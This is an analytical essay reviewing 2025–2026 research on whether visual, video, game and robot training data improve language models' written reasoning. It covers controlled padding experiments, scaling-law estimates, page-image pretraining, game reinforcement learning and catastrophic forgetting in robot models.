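In late 2025, Tong, Mou and colleagues gave the same problems to Sora 2 and to three leading language models that accept images: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

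| Test | Sora 2 | Best of the three language models |
|---|---|---|
| Judging points, lines and shapes by eye | 40.2% | 35.1% |
| Mazes | 13.3% | 0% |
| Completing symmetrical patterns | 81.9% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of ARC-AGI | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 36.7% | 94.6% |

Sora 2 led only on the first two tests, which can be solved largely by drawing a line or a path. The maze result also depends on how the problem is presented, since Wiedemer and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Veo 3 on small mazes written as text.

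When Sora 2 was tested on ARC-AGI-2 a year ago, video models and language models both scored close to zero. A manual check of 100 of Sora 2's attempts found three that were fully correct and another 14 that were mostly correct. Newer language models score far higher. A newer video model might also do better than Sora 2, but the low scores of Seedance 2.5 and Veo 3.1 on multi-step puzzles give little reason to expect as large an improvement.

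## Does training on images and video improve language and reasoning?

If training on video improves a model's general reasoning, the model should also do better on problems that contain no pictures. Several teams tested this in 2026 by training language models with and without images or video, then comparing them on the same written problems. The visual data left general language ability almost unchanged, but it seemed to help with written problems about space and movement.

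### Removing the pictures and keeping the captions

Most training images come with text, such as a caption or the web page around them. Adding captioned photographs to a model's training data therefore also adds text, and if the model gets better at language, the captions may be the reason. Captions can also make it worse at language, because they are written differently from ordinary prose. A fair test has to compare the model with one trained on all the same text but without the images.

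In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models from scratch. One model in each pair received real images, cut into patches, while the other received the same meaningless padding token in place of every patch. Both models received the same text in the same order, with the images or padding in the same positions, and used the same amount of compute. The loss covered only the text, so both models learned to predict the words of a caption, but only one had access to the picture it described.

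The team trained pairs of models at six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. The models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, for each token. A full training run had 325 billion tokens, of which 250 billion were ordinary text and 75 billion came from documents that combine images and text.

On ordinary text, the two versions had almost exactly the same loss. The difference ranged from 0.095% in favour of padding to 0.128% in favour of pictures, and averaged 0.006% in favour of padding. The fitted scaling laws had the same exponent, 0.198, and nearly the same irreducible loss, 1.829 with pictures and 1.831 without.

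The scaling law can convert these differences into compute. For a small difference in loss ΔL, the equivalent change in compute is roughly

ΔL / ((L − E) × β)

If the loss L is 2.2 (an invented figure), E is 1.83 and β is 0.198, the largest difference in favour of pictures is equivalent to using only about 4% more compute. The average difference is equivalent to about 0.2% more.

Pictures helped the models predict captions. Replacing the pictures with padding raised the loss on text in the image documents by about 3% at the smallest compute budget and 8% at the largest. The benefit grew smoothly with compute, but it measures how well a model uses a picture it is given, while the strong claim requires a benefit that remains when there is no picture.

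### Scores on written problems

The table gives the final scores of the 3-billion-parameter pair on tests that contain only text.

| Written test | Trained with pictures | Trained with padding |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 language tests | 46.33 | 45.75 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning in many subjects) | 27.68 | 25.49 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 52.39 | 53.83 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 26.30 | 26.25 |
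| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning puzzles) | 40.84 | 45.04 |
| Average of six groups of spatial tests | 44.25 | 39.87 |

The small lead on general language might be real. The model trained with pictures was ahead at 12 of the 13 checkpoints the team tested, by about 0.4 points on average. But the padding model gained 1.2 points over its last 50 billion tokens, so the final lead of 0.6 points is equivalent to only about 25 billion tokens of further training. At 590 million parameters, the padding model was slightly ahead. The lead also doesn't come from mathematics or the reasoning puzzles, where an improvement would matter most for the strong claim.

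The spatial problems describe a scene, a route or an arrangement of objects entirely in words. Training on pictures raised the final average score on these problems by 4.4 points, but the final test was one of the most favourable of the 13 run during training. The average lead across all 13 was about 1.9 points, and the padding model was level or slightly ahead in three of them.

The gains from pictures during training were steadiest in localisation (working out which object is where), navigation and planning, averaging 2.9, 3.0 and 5.2 points respectively. Spatial relations, geometry and physical common sense changed by less than 0.6 points on average. The small gain in physical common sense is surprising, since one might expect pictures to help most there. Perhaps people write about everyday objects often enough for a model to learn most of it from text.

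In Blocksworld, the planning test, a model must give a sequence of moves that builds a specified tower from separate blocks. Software carries out the moves, and an attempt succeeds only if they build the tower. On problems with 5 to 12 blocks, the model trained with pictures succeeded in 256 of 1,540 attempts and the padding model in 200. On one ten-block problem, the picture-trained model built the tower from the bottom up in all four attempts, while the padding model failed all four times.

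The model trained with pictures seems to have represented the finished arrangement better than the padding model, without being any better at following the rules. In 1,121 failures, the padding model made legal moves but stopped before finishing the tower, compared with 523 for the model trained with pictures. The model trained with pictures broke the rules about twice as often, frequently by trying to pick up a block that had another on top of it. Some of its advantage could be luck, because the team trained each model only once and Blocksworld scores vary a lot during training. The padding model's score rose from 5.9% to 21.0% in the last 25 billion tokens.

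A model can get better at spatial reasoning without a noticeable change in its average text loss. If spatial descriptions make up 1% of a text collection and training on images reduces the loss on them by 2%, the overall loss falls by about 0.02%, which is well within the variation between these pairs of models. Average loss is still a good measure of broad progress in language.

### The price of adding pictures

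A developer choosing training data also needs to know what else the same compute could have achieved. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, provides an estimate. The experiment kept ordinary text at 250 billion tokens and added up to 75 billion tokens of images with their text. Average scores on 16 text tests stayed about the same. Scores on two written spatial tests rose, with larger gains in larger models.

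The team then used its scaling laws to estimate how much total compute a mixed model needs to match the text loss of a text-only model. With the largest share of image data, the mixed model needed about 10% less compute for ordinary text, but the image data added another 30% on top of that:

0.899 × 1.3 ≈ 1.169

Matching the text-only model therefore took about 17% more compute. In the later padding experiment, removing the visual content made no difference to the text loss, so the 10% saving probably came from the words in the image documents. A developer who cares only about written language would do better to use the compute for ordinary text, if there is enough of it.

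### How pictures might help with text

One possible explanation is that training on images makes a model less likely to take shortcuts. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts images, answered 76.0% of questions correctly on a written retrieval task, compared with 62.6% for the language model it was built from. A typical question gives a long list of who lives in which city and who likes which food, then asks where the person who likes oranges lives.

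The two Qwen models differ in all the training that came after the split, so the team reproduced the effect in a small network. Each problem listed coloured shapes, gave every shape a label and asked for the label of one shape, such as the red one. The network trained on lists of up to eight shapes and solved these perfectly, but its accuracy on longer written lists was 37.2%. After further training in which pictures replaced some of the descriptions, still with no more than eight shapes, accuracy on the longer written lists rose to 69.5%.

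The team altered the network's internal activity and found that the text-only version relied on position. It had learned something like "the answer goes with the third item", which stops working when lists get longer than those in training. Position is a less reliable cue in images, because a shape can appear anywhere in the frame. Training on images pushed the network towards matching the colour itself, and it kept doing so when it returned to text.

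Visual training did improve a skill with text here, but the pictures need not have taught the network anything about the world. Inserting meaningless tokens into the written lists, without any pictures, produced nearly two thirds of the improvement, raising accuracy to 57.5%. Pictures and meaningless tokens together gave 83.6%. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu and colleagues gave the padding model the same spacing between pieces of text as its partner, so their spatial gains are harder to explain this way.

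Other evidence suggests that adding vision to a finished language model may not change how it represents text. *A Failure of Imagination* (2026) describes problems that ask how many shapes a set of lines forms. These are trivial with a drawing, but the written version gives only the lines' coordinates. Versions of Qwen-2.5 and Mistral trained to accept images showed no more visual structure in their representations of this text than the text-only versions did. Those models learned language before vision, whereas the models in *More Than Seeing* learned both from the start. If that explains the different results, the benefit depends on when developers add images as well as how many they add.

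### Adding raw video

Video could teach things that still images can't, including motion and the order of events. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and another on the same text plus 520 billion tokens of video without captions. The second model learned to predict the next word in text and generate the next frame in video.

The team measured language performance by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 13 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. The model trained with video had slightly lower perplexity than the text-only model on ordinary web text, and slightly higher perplexity on Notes, an internal Meta collection that is less like the training data. Replacing the video with captioned images raised perplexity on both. The team attributes this to the captions, because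 captions less similar to web text did more harm.

So video and text can share a network without interfering with each other, which was not obvious beforehand. But the model with video had trained on twice as many tokens in total, and the extra 520 billion tokens of video had almost no effect on the text loss. If the exponent for text data is about one third, as Liu and Gore argue, doubling the text instead would have cut the part of the loss caused by limited data by about a fifth (2^(−1/3) ≈ 0.79). Video could also have improved spatial reasoning without a visible change in perplexity, but the team did not report scores on written reasoning tests.

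### Raw video for an existing language model

Training from scratch is expensive, so developers would rather add video to an existing language model. Hwang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. After its pretraining on text and before the final tuning, they trained it on 64.4 billion tokens of raw video in seven million short clips. It learned to predict the representation of the next patch, with no captions or other text. They then tuned this model and a copy without the video training on the same 3.9 million images with questions and answers.

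| Average score | Original model | Tuned without video | Tuned after video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten image tests | not applicable | 48.7 | 53.8 |
| Four video tests | not applicable | 49.7 | 52.6 |
| Fourteen text tests | 51.4 | 48.0 | 48.9 |

The gain on images is large, and all ten scores rose. But the biggest improvements were in reading charts (8.2 points) and scanned documents (6.4 points), which have little to do with motion or physics. The score on a test of timing and order in videos rose by only 1.5 points. Training on video may mainly have helped the language model process visual tokens of any kind. Shuffling the frames before training would help settle this, because it would destroy the order of events but leave the pictures intact. Hwang and colleagues list this experiment as future work.

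The text scores are evidence that training on video did no harm, but they are little evidence that it improved reasoning. Tuning on images makes a language model worse at math, and the model trained on video lost less of its ability. Its GSM8K score fell from 73.4% to 54.8%, while the other model's fell to 49.9%. GSM8K and two other reasoning tests account for nearly all of the video model's 0.9-point advantage on the text tests, and the two models were level on average on the remaining 11. On one of the three reasoning tests, BIG-Bench Hard, the models differed by 5.5 points, but two tuning runs from the same starting point had differed by 11.7 points on that test, so the difference could be due to chance.

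The gains also stopped early. By 30% of the way through the video data, average image scores had risen by 4.9 points and average video scores by 3.1, and neither changed by more than half a point afterwards. This counts against the idea that a model keeps improving as developers add more video. The plateau might be specific to a small model and to clips of 16 frames taken five seconds apart, and the team suggests trying more frequent frames and longer clips.

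Training the model to predict a caption of the next frame gave similar image and video scores to training it to predict the frame's visual tokens, but lowered the average text score by 1.5 points. If this holds for larger models, developers can skip the expensive captioning of web video.

### Vision needs more data as models grow

Vision's greater need for data may also grow with the size of the model. Tong and colleagues estimated the best use of compute for language and for vision by training models of many sizes with fixed compute budgets. For a budget C, the best number of parameters N and tokens D grew as

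N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^b

For language, the optimal model size grew with compute to the power of about 0.47 and the optimal amount of data to the power of about 0.53, close to the even split in the Chinchilla law. For vision, the exponents were 0.37 for model size and 0.63 for data, so a larger share of extra compute should go to data.

To find how much data a model of a given size needs, C has to be eliminated. The first relation gives C ∝ N^(1/a), and substituting this into the second gives D ∝ N^(b/a). The exponents are then

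- language: 0.53 / 0.47 ≈ 1.13
- vision: 0.63 / 0.37 ≈ 1.70

The ratio of the data needed for vision to the data needed for language grows as N^(1.70 − 1.13), or N^0.57, where N is model size. Making a model 100 times larger multiplies this ratio by 100^0.57, or about 14.

The team repeated the estimate for mixtures of experts. The exponents were 0.41 and 0.59 for language and 0.36 and 0.64 for vision, so the ratio of vision data to language data needed grows as N^0.34. The table shows how much this ratio grows in each case, relative to a model with a billion parameters.

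| Parameters (active, for mixtures of experts) | Ordinary networks | Mixtures of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 | 1 |
| 100 billion | 14 times | 5 times |
| 1 trillion | 51 times | 10 times |

For example, if language and vision each need 20 billion tokens in an ordinary network with a billion parameters, one with a trillion parameters would need about 48 trillion language tokens and 2,500 trillion vision tokens. The vision figure is nearly twice the 1,350 trillion text-token equivalents that Villalobos and colleagues estimated for all the world's video, although the two figures rely on different ways of counting visual tokens.

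These are long extrapolations from small differences in slope. If the vision exponents were 0.39 and 0.61 instead of 0.37 and 0.63, the growth to 100 billion parameters would be about 7-fold rather than 14-fold. The exponents also differ between laboratories. In the July study, Wu and colleagues put the language exponents at about 0.65 and 0.35, which favours larger models much more strongly. They used a different network that did not generate images, so their vision results aren't directly comparable.

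The direction matters more than the exact factor. If vision does need relatively more data in larger models, developers of ordinary networks will have to undertrain them on vision or spend a growing share of their compute on it. Training on video could therefore take a great deal of investment, but that investment wouldn't necessarily improve reasoning.

### Pictures of pages

Of the kinds of visual training, training on images of documents has given the best results on abstract problems. Developers normally extract the text from scientific PDFs with software, which can garble equations and lose figures. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*, trained some models on the extracted text and others on images of the same pages, then tuned all the models identically. The image models learned to predict the representation of the next patch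 on the page. Both groups also trained on the same additional text.

The table gives the scores of Qwen 3.5 on written tests.

| Written test | Before | Extracted text | Page images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 82.3 | 83.9 | 85.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 77.8 | 76.2 | 79.3 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 81.6 | 89.6 | 90.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 14.4 | 15.7 | 16.7 |

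Three other models, two of which had no previous visual training, also scored higher on all of these tests when trained on page images instead of extracted text. The image training used about 20 billion visual tokens, while the text training used 80 billion tokens. Most of the improvements are small, but all 16 comparisons favored page images.

This is good evidence that language models can learn something from visual data that helps with written science problems, but much weaker evidence that they could learn it from footage of kitchens and streets. A scientific page is mostly writing, so predicting its next patch partly involves predicting its next words. The rest is equations, tables and diagrams that people made to explain ideas. The advantage of page images was largest for material with many of these, and disappeared for material that was mostly text.

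The extracted text may also have been a weak baseline, since it lowered Qwen 3.5's score on GPQA. Better extraction software might close some of the gap. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether their method would work with natural images or video. For now, the result is stronger evidence that models can get more out of existing writing than that they can draw on a new source of knowledge.

### Text helps vision more than vision helps text

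A commercial developer's results fit this pattern. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) compares models of equal size that Alibaba's Qwen team trained with matched compute, including one trained on text alone, one on vision alone and one on text, images, video and audio together. Adding visual and audio data did not measurably improve language ability, but adding text substantially improved vision and audio ability.

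Tong and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they combined different amounts of text and visual data. More text consistently improved the images a model generated, while more visual data made little difference to its language. They suggest that scores on the image tests depend on understanding the prompt, which the model learns from text.

The effect can be strong even when a model trains on text alone. In *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) first looked at why models struggle with questions about videos. They chose facts that all nine models they tested could identify correctly in a video, then asked questions that combined two of those facts. Average accuracy was only 64.1%, so the models often failed to combine facts they could identify separately.

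The team then trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which accepts video and audio, using only written questions. Its average on nine measures of audio-visual reasoning rose from 39.8 to 49.4, and reinforcement learning produced nearly all of the gain. Training on video and audio instead raised the average to 47.4 and took more than twice as many hours of computing. The written questions that worked best were about scripts from an existing video dataset, but questions that a text-only language model invented from scratch still raised the average by 7.7 points.

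Text-only training made the model worse at perception, such as identifying what was on screen. A short round of training on real video and audio fixed this and kept most of the gain in reasoning. The most efficient way to improve reasoning about video may therefore be to teach the reasoning in text and use video mainly to maintain perception.

The comparison is uneven because Cheng and colleagues used questions designed to exercise reasoning, while the image and video experiments used ordinary web data. A fairer test of transfer from vision to language would train a model on visual problems chosen for their difficulty and then measure its written reasoning. Still, if the strong claim is right, skills learned from vision should carry over to language, and the evidence is considerably better for transfer from language to vision.

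### How much do small models reveal?

The largest training run in *More Than Seeing* used about 6 × 10^21 operations. Leading language models use well over 10^25, more than a thousand times as many, and abilities sometimes appear only in larger models. In the same experiments, for example, no model trained with pictures completed any of the longer Blocksworld plans if it had fewer than 874 million active parameters.

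The result for text loss is the most likely to hold in larger models, because Wu and colleagues tested a range of sizes and budgets and found that the curves with and without pictures had the same slope. Pictures could still matter much to a frontier model's text loss if the curves separate beyond that range, but nothing in the data suggests that they will.

The spatial gain is much harder to extrapolate. From the smallest model to the largest, pictures added 0.3, 3.6, 0.0, 1.2, 1.2 and 4.4 points, which is too irregular to fit a scaling law. The benefit might keep growing with model size, as the 4.4-point gain and the July study weakly suggest, or it might shrink as larger models learn the same skills from text. Going from 874 million to 3 billion active parameters raised the padding model's spatial score by 10.8 points, more than twice what pictures added at the larger size.

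A supporter of the strong claim can reasonably object that Wu and colleagues tested still images, not video. Their models were also trained to predict only the text that came with each image, so training didn't reward learning anything about the image that the text didn't reflect. LeCun's argument is about predicting what happens next in the world, which requires video. The experiments that used raw video lacked either written reasoning tests or a control for the order of the frames. Repeating the padding experiment with video, and training the model to predict the frames, would answer much of this objection, and several laboratories can afford an experiment of that scale.

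Until then, these results are a reason to be careful with estimates, such as Epoch AI's, that combine visual and text tokens into a single stock. In the experiments with images and raw video, visual tokens added almost nothing to the prediction of ordinary text. Video could still be valuable for spatial reasoning and perception, but it doesn't appear to replace missing text.

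## Does learning to act in games or with robots improve general ability?

Most of the visual training that left written reasoning almost unchanged was passive. The models predicted captions, patches or frames, but never chose an action and saw its result. Some researchers think training needs to include action, because an AI system has to act to learn which causes produce which effects. Several teams have tested whether learning to act improves general ability by training language models to play games or control robots, then giving them unrelated problems.

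### The case for experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that AI will soon have learned most of what it can from human data in mathematics, coding and science. New theorems and inventions are not in that data, so further progress needs data that improves as the agent does. Silver and Sutton think this data must come from the agent's own interaction with its environment. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

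Silver and Sutton also worry that models will inherit mistakes in human thought. A model trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and one trained on those of 300 years ago would use Newtonian mechanics. People moved past these ideas by running experiments. Without a similar check against reality, Silver and Sutton write, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

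This is a good argument for letting AI systems test their ideas, but it doesn't specifically favour robots. AlphaProof's environment was software, and Silver and Sutton also count running code and operating a telescope remotely as experience. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks already provides some of this experience.

According to a Chinese news report, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026), Sutton has since said that the idea of world models as low-level physics simulators is extremely narrow, and that a model should answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?"

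Both men now run companies based on learning from experience. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence is valued at $5 billion, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). Sutton's Oak Lab aims to build agents that never stop learning. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Oak Lab's founders consider synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator.

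### Watching a machine and operating it

The claim that action teaches cause and effect has a precise version. Suppose a machine has a lamp and a fan, and a camera records nothing else. Half of the time both are on, and half of the time both are off. The machine might be linked, so that turning on the lamp starts the fan, or timed, with a hidden timer controlling both. The footage is the same in either case:

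P(fan on | lamp on) = 1

Now an agent turns on the lamp itself at random moments. Researchers write this as do(lamp on), meaning that the agent sets the lamp regardless of what normally controls it. The two machines then behave differently:

- linked: P(fan on | do(lamp on)) = 1
- timed: P(fan on | do(lamp on)) = 0.5

In a timed machine, a timer runs the fan half of the time, whatever the agent does. The chance that the fan would happen to be running in all ten separate trials is 0.5^10, or about one in 1,000, so ten actions can answer a question that a million hours of this footage could not.

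*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) cites a theorem that in almost all environments, observation can't determine every causal relation without further assumptions. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) illustrates the difference between seeing and doing with a car that brakes hard. Drivers often brake hard because a collision is close, so a model trained only by watching traffic might infer that braking causes crashes.

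However, recordings can include other people's interventions. A video of a child flipping switches at random records experiments, and so does much of the scientific literature. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) found that a system can learn how to experiment from passive data and use that skill once it can act. According to the paper, systems trained by acting are still likely to be more robust. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents that could only observe also did some cause-and-effect reasoning, within the limits of what observation can determine.

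An AI system therefore needs access to interventions, but it doesn't have to perform all of them itself. The theory also doesn't predict that learning to play a game or load a dishwasher will make a model better at algebra.

### From Snake to mathematics

If a model gets better at mathematics after playing a game, there are at least three possible explanations. It may have learned something about space and objects. It may have benefited from practice in step-by-step reasoning, which many kinds of puzzles with checkable answers could also provide. Or it may have become better at giving answers in the form a test requires. Only the first explanation would support the idea that physical experience contains something that text lacks.

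In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, on two simple games. In Snake, the model was shown a board with two snakes and some apples, and had to name the best next move and any moves that would kill its snake. In Rotation, it was shown two pictures of an object and had to identify whether the object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The training used reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers and a small bonus for the right format.

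Training on both games raised the model's average score on three picture-based mathematics tests from 47.7% to 50.6%. A model trained on mathematics from the same starting point scored 50.1%. The team also varied the Snake training, which helps distinguish between the explanations. CLEVR+ consists of arithmetic questions about pictures of 3D blocks.

| Training on Snake | Mathematics | CLEVR+ | Geometry |
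|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 54.9 | 44.8 |
| Standard method | 49.4 | 82.6 | 55.0 |
| Random moves marked as correct | 47.5 | 55.4 | 47.5 |
| Board described only in text | 48.5 | 80.1 | 50.3 |
| No hints on how to reason | 48.0 | 80.4 | 50.1 |
| Supervised training on the same data | 38.0 | 71.5 | 32.1 |

Practice with the answer format explains little of the gain. The model trained on random moves also had to name best and worst moves, but it barely improved. Pictures weren't essential, since using text descriptions of the board instead produced about 80% of the average gain.

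Practice in reasoning most likely explains the large jump on CLEVR+. Three models from other teams, trained on more conventional reasoning problems, scored between 79% and 83% on the same questions, so the game itself wasn't necessary.

The gain in mathematics is much smaller and depends partly on the prompts. It fell from 1.7 points to 0.3 when the team removed hints, such as advice to calculate the distance to the nearest apple. Some Rotation prompts included a rotation matrix and a worked example, so the paper's claim that the model saw no equations is not quite right. Without such hints, Rotation still raised the mathematics score by 1.2 points.

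There is some evidence that the models learned about space. Training on Snake helped more with questions about coordinates, while training on Rotation helped more with questions about angles and lengths. But the hints in the prompts covered some of the same topics, so the models could have learned this from the text rather than from the games.

The experiment also involved very little acting. Another program generated the Snake positions, and the model answered a question about each one, but its answers didn't affect what came next. When the team allowed enough attempts at each problem, the original model solved more problems than the trained one. Training seems to have made correct answers more frequent without widening the range of problems the model could solve.

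### Games compared with mathematics and code

In a larger experiment, the model's actions did have consequences. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games, including puzzles, mazes and dungeon exploration, displayed as grids of text characters. They used the same method to train a second copy on 100 mathematics problems and a third on 100 programming problems. All the models then made three attempts at each of 3,100 computer-generated reasoning puzzles from Reasoning Gym.

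| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Programming | 59.0% |
| Mathematics | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

This is the best controlled evidence that games can improve reasoning, but their lead over mathematics is not robust. The team trained each model only once, and another run could reverse the order. When answers were limited to about 2,000 or 8,000 tokens, the mathematics model did better. The team also trained that model repeatedly on the same 100 problems, while the games kept generating new situations, so a larger set of problems might have produced a stronger mathematics model.

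Part of the improvement may come from finishing more answers within the length limit. The original model reached the limit on 22.6% of its answers, compared with 6.5% for the model trained on games. If slightly under half of the additional finished answers were correct, they would account for the whole 7.4-point gain. The models trained on mathematics and programming also reached the limit less often than the original, so this doesn't explain the differences between the three kinds of training.

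Physical knowledge is a poor explanation for the gains, because the model received no images and the games were highly simplified. With the limit at about 8,000 tokens, training on games added 16 points on graph problems and 12 on algebra, but only 3 on geometry, where spatial knowledge should matter most.

The improvement also didn't extend to more established tests. Accuracy went from 78.6% to 78.4% on competition mathematics, and from 9.6% to 7.2% on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

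*Stratagem* (2026) reports more success, with substantial gains in mathematics, general reasoning and code after a language model played games against itself. The model received extra reward for abstract reasoning that could apply outside the game, because a reward for winning alone doesn't distinguish such reasoning from tricks that work only in that game. The gains therefore seem more likely to come from practice in reasoning than from anything the model learned about the game's world.

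Training on games that look more like the physical world has instead lowered general ability. *SIMA 2*, the agent that practised in Genie 3's generated worlds, first learned to play 3D games with a keyboard and mouse, mostly from recordings of people playing. Its final scores were 8% lower on programming, 15% lower on competition mathematics and 20% lower on graduate-level science than those of the Gemini model it was built on. The scores fell even though the developers mixed ordinary Gemini training data with the gameplay.

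Google DeepMind describes these losses as modest, which is fair for an agent whose main job is to play games. But they don't support the strong claim, which requires a gain. The loss in mathematics was 26% after imitation alone, and reinforcement learning then recovered part of it. Xie and colleagues also found that supervised training on game data hurt mathematics while reinforcement learning helped, so the effect may depend more on the training method than on learning to act itself.

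### Robot training and forgetting

Training on robot data can do far more damage. The model underlying a VLA can describe pictures and hold a conversation, but standard robot training rewards only correct movements, so it can overwrite the parameters that support language. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), Qwen3-VL scored 88.87% on POPE, a yes-or-no test of whether a model can tell which objects are in a picture. After training on robot data alone, it scored 0.04%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model had evidently stopped giving usable answers, and the score is weak evidence of how well it could still interpret pictures. But the problem goes beyond test format, since *LangForce* (2026) describes a standard VLA that could no longer converse coherently even in plain text.

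The simplest remedy is to freeze the original model and train only an added action network. This preserves the model's language ability, but *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) points out that it limits how well the model can adapt its representations to robot control.

Another remedy, co-training, mixes ordinary questions about images with the robot data. Results vary a lot. SIMA 2's developers considered their mixture crucial, but in *TwinBrainVLA* equal amounts of the two kinds of data did not prevent forgetting. *Actions as Language* (2025) found that π0.5, despite co-training, did much worse than the paper's own model on most visual question tests. The paper's method describes robot actions in words and trains only small adapters, which the team believes did most to prevent forgetting.

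Physical Intelligence's *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) blocks one particular source of damage. The action expert, which produces the movements, starts with random parameters. If training passed its early errors back to the language model, it would change useful representations in response to what is mostly noise. The method therefore uses a stop-gradient, as JEPAs do. In simplified form,

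loss = token error + ‖Expert(sg(h)) − a‖²

where h is the language model's representation of the scene and instruction, and a is the correct action. The action expert can use h, but its errors can't change the language model. The language model learns about robots separately, by predicting actions as tokens, and can also train on ordinary images and text.

With this method, robots followed instructions better in tasks such as clearing a table. That suggests the models kept more of their language ability, but the test did not measure written reasoning.

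Of two newer methods, *LangForce* adds a training objective that makes the robot's actions depend strongly on the instruction. Its model could still converse and averaged 66.5% success in four simulated tasks, compared with 55.2% for the standard VLA. The other, *Bring Back Language to Actions*, leaves training unchanged and merges the parameters of the finished VLA with those of the original model.

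All these methods aim to recover an ability the model had before it was trained on robot data. None of the papers shows that robot data raised written reasoning above that starting level, so there is no demonstrated gain to attribute to knowledge of the physical world. No controlled study appears to have compared how robot data and an equal amount of other training affect written reasoning.

### Reasoning about the physical world in words

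Embodied-reasoning models avoid part of the problem because they answer questions about physical scenes, such as where to grasp a mug or which step of a task comes next, and leave the movements to a VLA. Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics-ER in *Gemini Robotics* (2025), together with ERQA, a test of this kind of reasoning. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists about a dozen families of these models, including NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason1, which learns physical common sense through supervised training and reinforcement learning.

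*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) also tested the general ability of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, including on the GPQA science questions and the Aider Polyglot programming test. The paper describes the model as "retaining the generality of a frontier model". That is better than the forgetting seen in many VLAs, but it does not show that learning robotics improved the model's general ability.

The same paper reports that the model's embodied reasoning improves when it uses more computation before answering, so general skill in step-by-step reasoning probably explains some of its success with physical questions. Familiarity with the answer format may also help. Many of these models have to answer by marking a point or a path on an image, and practice at this could raise their scores without teaching them anything new about objects.

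Researchers could separate the explanations by training three copies of one model with equal compute, one on physical questions, one on equally difficult puzzles with no physical content, and one on physical questions with random answers marked as correct. They would then test each copy on written mathematics and programming. If the copy trained on physical questions with correct answers improved most, the result would directly support the strong claim. No laboratory appears to have published such a comparison for an embodied-reasoning model.

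## Does general AI progress need these data at all?

Models that learn mostly from text, code and problems with checkable answers have improved faster than most people expected. If general ability depended on video or robot data, their progress should be slowing. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress that followed and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all been too cautious. In March 2025, Todd had argued that pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra computation while answering, and software that lets models work as agents would all keep producing gains through 2028. So far they have, and none of the four requires a new source of data.

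### Mathematics and AI research

Progress has been fastest in mathematics. The podcaster Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that in 2023 a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By autumn 2026 an OpenAI model had solved, in 88 hours, the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. AI has also produced hundreds of results that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had sought for decades.

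Patel thinks AI research will go the same way, because it too has measures that a computer can check, such as a model's loss on text it has not seen. Improvements found with such measures are often general. Patel (2026) points out in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve translation. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs. This is the best argument that narrow, checkable tasks can be enough for general progress. A model that is good only at AI research could still help find a training method that improves everything else.

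AI already seems to be speeding up AI research. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast from the AI Futures Project, relies on this assessment and puts AI's contribution at a factor of 1.7, which matches 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7. But METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times, and the same calculation then gives 1.2 to 2.4 for AI's part.

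Better use of existing data also accounts for much of the progress in pretraining. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement than better designs. The data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and generating synthetic data. This suggests that the limited supply of human text is less of a constraint than it looks. The study can't show what a huge collection of video would have added, because it compared only existing public datasets.

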